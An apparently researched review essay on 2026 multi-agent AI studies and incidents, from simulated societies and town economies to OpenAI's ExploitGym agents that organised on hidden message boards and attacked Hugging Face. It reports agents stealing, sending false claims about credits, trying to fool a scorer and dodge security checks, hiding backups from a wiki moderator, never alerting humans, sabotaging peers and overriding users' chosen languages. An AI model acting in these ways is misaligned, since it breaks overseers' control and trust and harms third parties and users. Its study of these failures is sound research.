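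Each agent had three kinds of memory: a searchable, time-stamped record of events, a diary of summarised experiences, and a list of its relationships, including how much it trusted each other agent. It could use more than 120 tools, but many worked only in certain places. Voting, for example, took place in the town hall. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. To earn more, agents presented their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. Proposals that won 70% of the vote could change the rules or remove an agent.

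The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had working tools for the first three.

| World | Crimes | Alive at the end | Votes cast | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | moderate number | 55–85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (about 4 days) | few | 55–85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within 7 days) | none | – |
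| Mixed | 352 | 3 | most of the five | about 55% |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company behind the platform. They cover successful punches, thefts and arson. The paper reports only 237 violations in the mixed world, and neither document explains the difference.

### Orderly and criminal models

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article, summarized the results in its headline, which described Claude as the safest and reported that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. The crime rate alone does not explain the extinction. Ten Grok agents committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day over four days, and ten Gemini agents committed crimes at almost exactly the same rate over 15 days, yet all the Gemini agents survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes but died because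 they neglected to do what survival required, so a low crime count does not show that a society is working.

The comparison between models is also weaker than it looks in the table. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad outcomes, but they report figures for only one run of each, so readers can't tell how much the totals vary. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model, while the other three were small, cheap versions, and Grok ran with reasoning turned off. Some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from how each company trains its models.

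The prompts also encouraged some of the crimes. Agents had to keep up an influence score, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, while adding that violence was criminal. The role description for the intelligence specialist included "take what you can", and the one for the conflict mediator recommended "physical confrontations". These two agents had the first fight in the Grok world. As the mediator hit back, it shouted "punch the complacency out!", and its role description had called complacency the enemy.

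All the models received the same prompts, so the wording alone can't explain why Claude agents committed no crimes and Gemini agents committed hundreds. But the experiment measures how each model handles a prompt that both forbids violence and presents it as useful. Rerunning the worlds with prompts that don't present violence as useful would show how much crime remains.

Claude's record in government is also hard to interpret. The agents voted in favour 98% of the time, although the prompt told them not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rule may have exaggerated the agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had supported it. The 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, so voting often seems to have ended before everyone had voted, and any later opposition would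 not have been recorded. The Claude agents added 32 articles to the town's constitution, but the study did not measure whether they obeyed them.

The Claude world was not especially honest either. Its agents sent 18 messages falsely claiming to have run out of credits, counting only claims that the researchers could check against the credit records. That was the most of any world; the mixed world had seven, Grok's had four and Gemini's had three. But the 18 messages came from only a few episodes, because a lie sent to five agents counted five times.

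### The mixed world

The mixed world had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count. The table gives violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
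| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Their best evidence is Grok's tenfold drop, but that figure comes from comparing three agents in three roles with ten agents in ten roles. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would be fairer. Violence in the Grok world also spread through chains of retaliation, and those chains may have ended sooner because there were fewer Grok agents to hit back, without anyone adopting a new norm.

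All of Claude's violations came from one agent, Kade. After Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Emergence AI presents this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation explains it just as well, since Kade targeted only the agent that had harmed it. Stealing from an uninvolved agent would have been better evidence of a learned norm.

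Crime in the mixed world levelled off late in the run, and the paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. Emergence AI's simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. One of them, Mira, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The study did not test the effect of memory, because every agent had the same three memory systems. Kade's threat listed the buildings Flora had burned, so remembered grievances probably mattered. Deleting those memories from a copy of Kade and presenting it with the same situation would test this.

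### Fifty agents, ten times over

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of single runs by running the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 70 hours each. Every run began from the same starting state, so only random sampling and timing could make the runs differ. Each agent had an invented personality and a memory that it wrote for itself, and could communicate through a public feed, private messages and group chats. The agents had no task.

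In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs, defined as pairs in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Each hour, a talking pair had a 57% chance of falling silent, and a silent pair had a 1.4% chance of starting again. About 4% of talking pairs became lasting pairs, which then had an 81% chance of continuing each hour. If that chance stays constant, they continue for about five hours on average.

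Some pairs formed in several of the ten runs. Sociable agents would repeat some pairs by chance, so Alisch and colleagues compared the results with shuffled networks in which every agent kept its number of partners. Pairs that formed in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled networks, and pairs that formed in at least five were 2.7 times as common.

Similar personalities hardly predicted which pairs would last. The tone of the first contact was a somewhat better predictor. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours became lasting pairs 1.24 times as often as average, but knowing this did not improve a prediction based on how much the two had talked.

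Across the ten runs, 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour were stable. Changing the model or the personalities made much more difference than repeating the run. The original agents, which used Qwen3.5, had 3.2 lasting partners on average, while agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash had 39 out of a possible 49, although in only one run. With Qwen3.5 and personalities based on real survey answers, the average was 13. Agents therefore narrow into a few pairs only in some setups. There is even less evidence that particular pairs recur outside the original setup. The pattern did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, or in five runs with each of three other sets of personalities, though five runs were too few to detect it even in the original setup.

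This study did test memory. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality, swapped either its personality prompt or its memory with those of 20 ordinary agents, and then gave the resulting agents personality tests. Either swap moved an agent's scores about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and swapping memory had a slightly larger effect. All 20 swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects of prompt and memory might differ for other personalities.

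In a further test in a running world, four agents received another agent's memory and conversation history. They kept their own personality prompts but took on much of the other agent's wording, mood and choice of channel. Because they received the conversation history as well, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the stored memory.

### Artefacts that outlive their makers

In most simulations, an agent's knowledge disappears with it unless it has told another agent. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world in which agents search for food, reproduce and die, but can leave behind named texts called artefacts. Each agent's private memory is a short note that it rewrites at every step. When an agent stands on the same square as an artefact, the harness adds the artefact's text to that agent's prompt, so what an agent wrote can still affect others after it dies.

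The researchers compared runs under different conditions, and a separate language model classified the agents' behaviour, their groups and which artefacts built on earlier ones. They report cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government, and trace differences between runs to particular inventions. In one run, an artefact contained an order for everyone to report to a "command hub". Manifestos for independence appeared in response, and a later artefact contained a threat to destroy unauthorised collaborations. These findings depend on how accurately the model classified the logs, and words like "manifesto" and "mandate" may make a few texts look like a political movement.

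Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a public version of the world, which the company opened that summer. Its staff planted a joke scripture with six commandments about ranking well in searches by language models. Only eight agents read the original, but agents expanded it over generations into more than 2,550 rules. A group of 675 self-named "Destroyers" then burned 98.6% of the texts. The surviving text contained instructions to tell the truth, show one's work and respect consent. Planted texts did not always spread; only five agents read a copy of Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*.

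Another text instructed its readers to copy it into everything they wrote, and it spread to 587 artefacts by 128 agents. This is a self-feedback loop across a whole population, because each copy enters new prompts and some of those prompts lead to more copies, even after the first author has died.

Cognizant writes that nobody designed these behaviours, but visitors can add their own agents. One that robbed a newborn was called bad_troll, which suggests that its owner intended something like this. The company picked the most striking stories from a single world. Running a parallel world in which artefacts vanished with their makers would show how much of this history depended on the artefacts.

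### The cost of saving others

The Energy Society isolates survival pressure better than Emergence World does. Its agents are small models that lose energy for every token they produce and earn it by answering exam questions. Hansen and colleagues ran five agents for 30 rounds, five times per condition, and mainly compared a selfish goal with a group goal.

With the selfish goal, no agent donated. With the group goal, 29% of the Gemma agent's actions were donations, and nearly all donations went to the agents running on the two largest models, which wrote the most and ran out of energy first. The agent on the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed active for an average of 10.4 rounds instead of 5.2. But it gained back only 0.36 units of energy for each unit it used, so keeping it running lowered the group's total energy and worked against the group goal. The Gemma agent, which never shut down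 with the selfish goal, shut down in two of the five runs with the group goal.

Survival pressure led to little open aggression among these agents. When the researchers offered a cheap way to sabotage jobs, one agent used it four times, always when it had the selfish goal, and the others never did. Unlike the Emergence World prompt, however, this study's prompt did not present aggression as useful.

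Hansen and colleagues also removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds, which mainly made the agents worse at judging risks. Hard questions rose from 38% to 57% of attempts with the selfish goal and from 36% to 58% with the group goal, apparently because agents no longer saw how often they had failed. Removing discussion made agents worse at dividing up the work. They chose the same job as another agent, and so risked splitting the reward, about 21 times per run with either goal, up from 13 with the selfish goal and 9 with the group goal.

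### A town where money stops moving

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) report the largest set of repeated runs. They placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses, and tracked every rupee across 91 runs. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in runs with six tourist arrivals an hour as in runs with 0.5, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each earned 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which was within the range of chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of prices in both sets of runs. In a human town, one would expect some of the extra revenue to reach workers or push up prices.

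The agents could change prices, but they used the pricing tool only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 tool calls. It seems more likely that they seldom considered changing prices than that they judged the prices to be right. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, which would help separate the two explanations, but they have not tested this.

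Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and 13 days later they still held 96.7% of it. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

The length of a run also affected the results. After two weeks, agents' wealth rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting rankings, so the distribution seemed fixed. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and to 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

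The researchers then replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs. Median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved between wealth groups. Each measured outcome shifted in the same direction in all nine pairs. For any one outcome, the probability of this happening by chance is $2/2^9$, or about 0.4%.

In six pairs of runs, removing memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Median wealth was 4% lower without memory, which could easily be chance, and with only six pairs the test could detect only very consistent changes. The agents also barely used their memory when they had it, averaging 1,369 memory calls per run, or about one per agent per day. Conversation was rare because 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly due to a limit on simultaneous conversations. Memory may matter much more in a town where agents get to know one another.

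### What recurs across the platforms

Changing the model changed the society in all three studies that compared models. The town economy study provides the best evidence because it used matched runs. The differences in Emergence World are more dramatic but less certain.

Broad patterns repeated more reliably than particular events. The 50-agent societies narrowed into pairs in every run, but only some of the pairs were the same. TerraLingua may be less repeatable because its agents build on earlier texts, so an early accident can persist for generations. Chance may have mattered in a similar way in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where the first round of written strategies seemed to shape what followed.

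The three studies that tested memory reached different results, but they measured different things. Two found that memory affected how individual agents described themselves and which risks they took. The third found no effect on wealth and prices in a town where agents seldom used their memory. None tested whether memory keeps a feud or an alliance going, which is where Emergence World suggests it would matter most.

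Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week is enough to tell where a society is heading. That may be true of a collapse like Grok's, which took four days. But the town's distribution of wealth looked fixed after two weeks, then changed considerably over the following months.

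## June to July 2026: Isolated OpenAI agents that found one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart set up their own message board and organised themselves there, whereas agents on the Moltbook forum had rarely held conversations. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

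Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical account. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. They did this work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

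The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own closed environment, and some could run for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents misused shared infrastructure to communicate and tried to mislead the automated scorer.

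### From a call for help to a hierarchy

On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the flaw in its program could never reveal the secret and posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a smaller board that PHASEONE10841 didn't know about some five hours earlier, so agents had the idea of starting a board at least twice.

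Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Some agents found "exact duplicates", other agents with the same task, and formed teams with them. As the board grew, agents increasingly posted findings for any other agent to use. Of the messages that the investigators could sort using text rules, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, 10% reported results and 5% coordinated work, for instance by claiming a job or calling for work to stop. The rest were automatic logs.

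The July agents had stronger reasons to answer one another than Moltbook's agents did. Many faced the same obstacle, and they ran for hours or days with earlier exchanges still in their context.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, but the agents had been told that other methods would fail, and after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. Most of the board's later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from attempts to get past this check, which didn't exist. The AI Village's agents had also organised around something imaginary, but they had rejected a correction, whereas the July agents had a reasonable basis for their belief and nobody corrected it.

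About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research, and also passed on the mistaken belief about the scorer.

The successor decided that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, so it divided the research into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they accepted. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

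Nobody had put this agent in charge. It probably helped that the agent had its predecessor's notes and could keep running after many of the others had stopped.

### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

The spread of mailboxes shows how a convention formed. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a labelled space where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and apparently came up with the same idea independently. A few minutes after opening its mailbox, it wanted to reply to a colleague, found that the colleague had no mailbox, and posted on the main list instead. The colleague later wrote to the second agent's mailbox and opened one of its own. About eight hours after the second agent opened its mailbox, another appeared, and seven minutes later an agent that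 had looked at it copied the idea. The copy eventually collected 124 entries.

The second agent's fallback suggests a convention rather than a shared habit, because the agent adjusted to a colleague that hadn't yet adopted the practice. This is only one case, but it comes from a live incident in which no experimenter set up the choice.

Agents also developed rules for shared work. Each shared file or project could have an owner, and agents could use HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A colleague had a spare copy but hesitated, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the colleague and took over again.

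The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. The investigators collected such cases but didn't measure how often agents obeyed the rules.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. A coordinator then announced that go-aheads would need a cryptographic signature, which shows that a message comes from the same author as earlier signed ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

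Owners, holds, vetoes and signatures are familiar from software teams, and the models' training text must contain many examples of them. This can explain why the agents adopted these practices so readily. But they must have learned from one another which agent owned which file and whether a colleague had a mailbox, because those details can't have been in the training text.

### A memory that outlived its authors

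Each of these agents had one task and stopped when its run ended, so none was persistent in the way an OpenClaw agent is. The board still gave the group a shared memory that outlasted individual runs. PHASEONE10841's notes could guide its successor, and later agents could read what earlier ones had tried.

Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. After one reset, an agent found messages there that it didn't remember sending. Some agents began saving backups of their notes on the board.

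At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know which process. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept using the board and introduced signatures the following day. Later agents rediscovered the board and signed many more messages. As in TerraLingua, text that agents had left behind continued to shape what others did.

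OpenAI reports a more serious case from 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. The later agents could build on the earlier agents' results without having worked them out themselves.

Other agents had used the same infrastructure to exchange messages since May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the affected system for security reasons, which erased all the messages. Agents were communicating again within two days, so they didn't need an old board to start a new one. The research model may have learned the habit in training, because OpenAI trained it while the earlier boards existed.

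### Why they joined the attack

On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. The next morning it showed that it could obtain private data from the company, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason that appeared in their reasoning:

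| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60% of the agents joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so orders from a coordinator can't explain most of the rush. Most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful.

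The tags are rough, however. Each agent received 3.7 tags on average, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that old records "could have novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons for continuing, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. It is hard to tell how much the second reason influenced the agent, because it may have already decided to continue and cited its peers as an excuse.

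### Help without return

Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents leaving the common work to others to focus on their own tasks. In *OpenSocialJax*, by contrast, agents increasingly left the cleaning to their teammates. But cleaning a river takes time away from picking apples, while posting a finding takes only a moment.

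Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end a run or ruin an agent's chance of passing. The group used these experiments to learn how the scorer worked or to test a way of replacing a program. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the shortcut answer.

A simple inequality shows why such agents were easy to recruit. Let $p$ be an agent's remaining chance of passing, $B$ the number of extra passes it expects its experiment to bring other agents, and $w$ the value it places on another agent's pass compared with its own. If the experiment is certain to end its chances, volunteering makes sense when

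$$wB > p$$

As an invented example, suppose $p$ is 5% and the experiment has a 10% chance of helping 200 others pass, so $B$ is 20. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.25% of its own. If it thinks it has no chance of passing, any concern for others is enough. An agent that volunteers when it has almost nothing to lose therefore reveals very little about how much it would sacrifice.

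The more informative cases involve agents that thought they still had something to lose. One agreed to end its run early, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it would lose nothing from the experiment, which could "save hundreds". The agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and its earlier promise required it to go ahead. Another agent had a very large budget left and asked itself whether stopping would forfeit its chance. After others urged it to stop, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

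Both agents believed they were probably disqualified, so even these cases are ambiguous. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high. Agents seem to have given some weight to their peers while still considering their own scores. A better test would offer the same experiment to agents with a good chance of passing.

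### One vetoed email and no reports

The group's rules prevented one harmful act. An agent that had gained access to email credentials considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person, and asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent complied. The veto came under the name of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way for the attack. Ethical limits evidently had some effect, but agents applied them very unevenly. One agent refused to take part in the attack, while another kept using stolen access but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

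No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." None tried to find a way. Some agents posted to the board instead. For example, one that had seen an exposed private key called on the other agents to contain the problem. By then some agents treated the board as an authority, although no person was reading it.

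The transcripts give only limited support for the idea that the agents' silence was a conspiracy against people. The agents often reasoned about fooling the scorer and avoiding automatic security checks, but only rarely about deceiving humans. The clearest examples of deceiving humans were misleading descriptions attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. It may not have occurred to most agents that reporting was an option.

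### The wiki in June

Agents had already gathered in the same way on the public internet. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors describe finding about 18,000 posts, mostly on a small German wiki for software developers, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI later acknowledged the activity.

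The agents were doing multi-step web searches, and OpenAI had not meant them to be able to write to websites. Willison (2026) gives the sequence of events in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They left one another answers, apparently because their tasks had a time limit. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly in early July.

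NDTV's *Inside OpenAI wiki incident* reports more than 3,700 agent names. The number of agents may be smaller, because one agent can use several names. It is still unclear how so many agents found the same little-used wiki.

Von Arx and colleagues think that these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. One possible link is that the July agents began their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that this habit came from the wiki. If training had rewarded agents for posting on the wiki, the habit could have passed into later versions of the model without any agent reading the old pages. Wijk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the prefix put messages at the top of the list. PHASEONE10841 may also have copied it from an existing folder's name. The prefix alone is too little evidence to decide between these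 explanations.

Agents may have gathered elsewhere too. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are small, and many lack independent confirmation.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Impossible tasks are the best-supported trigger for the July board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

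$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Time may partly explain this, since an agent that solves its task stops early and has less chance to find the board. OpenAI also reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were generally more likely to take part. An agent that couldn't finish had both a reason and the time to look for help. But agents don't need impossible tasks to behave this way. The wiki agents had ordinary searches to do, and a deadline and the chance to share answers seem to have been enough.

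Training probably made the agents look for help in this way. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official tool. In a later review, it found that some had also learned during training to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. These findings fit the quick return of messaging after OpenAI erased the old board. The evidence is still correlational, and a trial of the same model trained without those examples would be much stronger evidence.

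The research model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but neither report gives the number of agents that OpenAI launched on each model. The research model may therefore have been more inclined to join, or just more common. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour wasn't unique to one experimental model.

Being copies may have made it easier for the agents to organise. They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense without explanation, and they invented both message boards and mailboxes more than once, as one would expect from models with the same weights and similar tasks. This doesn't show that they helped one another because they were copies, since they also shared an obstacle, and a general way around it would have benefited agents on any model. In the laboratory, the effects of telling agents that they were playing themselves depended on the wording. Giving copies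 unrelated goals, or giving different models the same impossible task, could separate the two explanations.

Social proof, the tendency to treat what others do as a sign of what is right or sensible, is a plausible cause of the rise in participation on 11 July, from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% once an agent had shown that the attack worked. But that demonstration also gave every agent better evidence that joining would be worthwhile. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some agents a working attack that no peers are using, and others an attack that many peers are pursuing but that hasn't yet worked.

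The agents may have improvised the board and failed to report because they had no approved channel. An approved channel could at least have let staff see the conversations. It might not have prevented the cheating, since the agents knew their plans were outside the task, and none of those that considered alerting a human looked for a way to do so.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises other systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI doesn't identify the model or say whether the agents could communicate, so the result isn't evidence that a group would have behaved equally well.

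Nobody could run these tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues also had just six days on OpenAI's premises to analyze many transcripts that ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the analysis agents deliberately lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

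Despite these weaknesses, the broad sequence of events and the scale of the cooperation are fairly secure, because the messages survive and the investigators could trace 99 of a random sample of 100 to a likely author in their transcripts. The figures for the agents' motives and for how many considered reporting are less secure, because they depend on how an AI interpreted another AI's reasoning.

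### How unusual was it?

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

"Outlier" is a fair description of the damage but not of the communication, which had happened before. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a board, but decided they didn't need to stop it. The wiki had filled up with posts between those dates.

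Critics object that outsiders could examine only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from the later dates. The investigation therefore left out the boards in training, the wiki and the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Mowshowitz criticises the omission of the wiki in particular, and complains in *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* that the company's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning. These gaps make it harder to establish causes, because records from training could show how the habit began, and records of the later agents could show how much they took from the board.

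In Cotra's personal view, the incident was far more serious than OpenAI's description suggests. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents that edited a test or read an answer file. In this incident, hundreds of agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs, and they tried to falsify evidence. Cotra argues that another step of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

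That estimate is a judgement about a trend, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The July agents also fell well short of such an operation. They never found a general way past the scorer during the period the investigators studied, and most of their plans concerned a test that would end within days. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to hide from people. The concern is that agents with the same ability to organise might one day have a reason to try harder to hide.

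## August to September 2026: Agents in conflict, and agents that report cheating

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly helped one another, and they lost almost nothing by sharing what they found. Two laboratory studies from August and September 2026 examined agents with competing goals. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions, and they sabotaged one another. Google DeepMind had 100 agents compete for credit on mathematics problems, and when some began to cheat, about a quarter of the group objected.

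### Three agents and one program

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents running on the same Claude model each had to port the same Python program on a shared machine, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript, so at most one could succeed. The agents didn't know about each other at the start and had no ready-made way to communicate. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

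The agents discovered one another because their work kept conflicting on the shared machine. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. This was wrong at first, since the others were only following orders. It soon became true, because each agent's attempts to protect its work gave the others real evidence of sabotage. Agents locked one another out of the machine, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own.

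Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax, a software vendor, puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

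The 98% figure reflects how the runs ended and little of what the agents did before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and negotiated. Mythos Preview described a lockout in its reasoning as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

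Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. That is plausible, but these models differ from the newer ones in many other ways. Telling the agents at the start that their colleagues also had legitimate instructions would show how much the misunderstanding mattered.

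### What the users got

Some truces left users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent proposed such a contest after working out that Rust would probably win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the agents had no authority to make this decision. A user may want Go because their team knows it, even if Rust is faster.

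It is less clear what the agents told their users. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, they left notes in the project's files that explained the conflict, apologised and asked for a human to step in, but users would see these notes only if they opened the files. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program). According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents did not tell users what they had done. Anthropic's report neither supports nor contradicts that claim, because it contains no count of what users learned.

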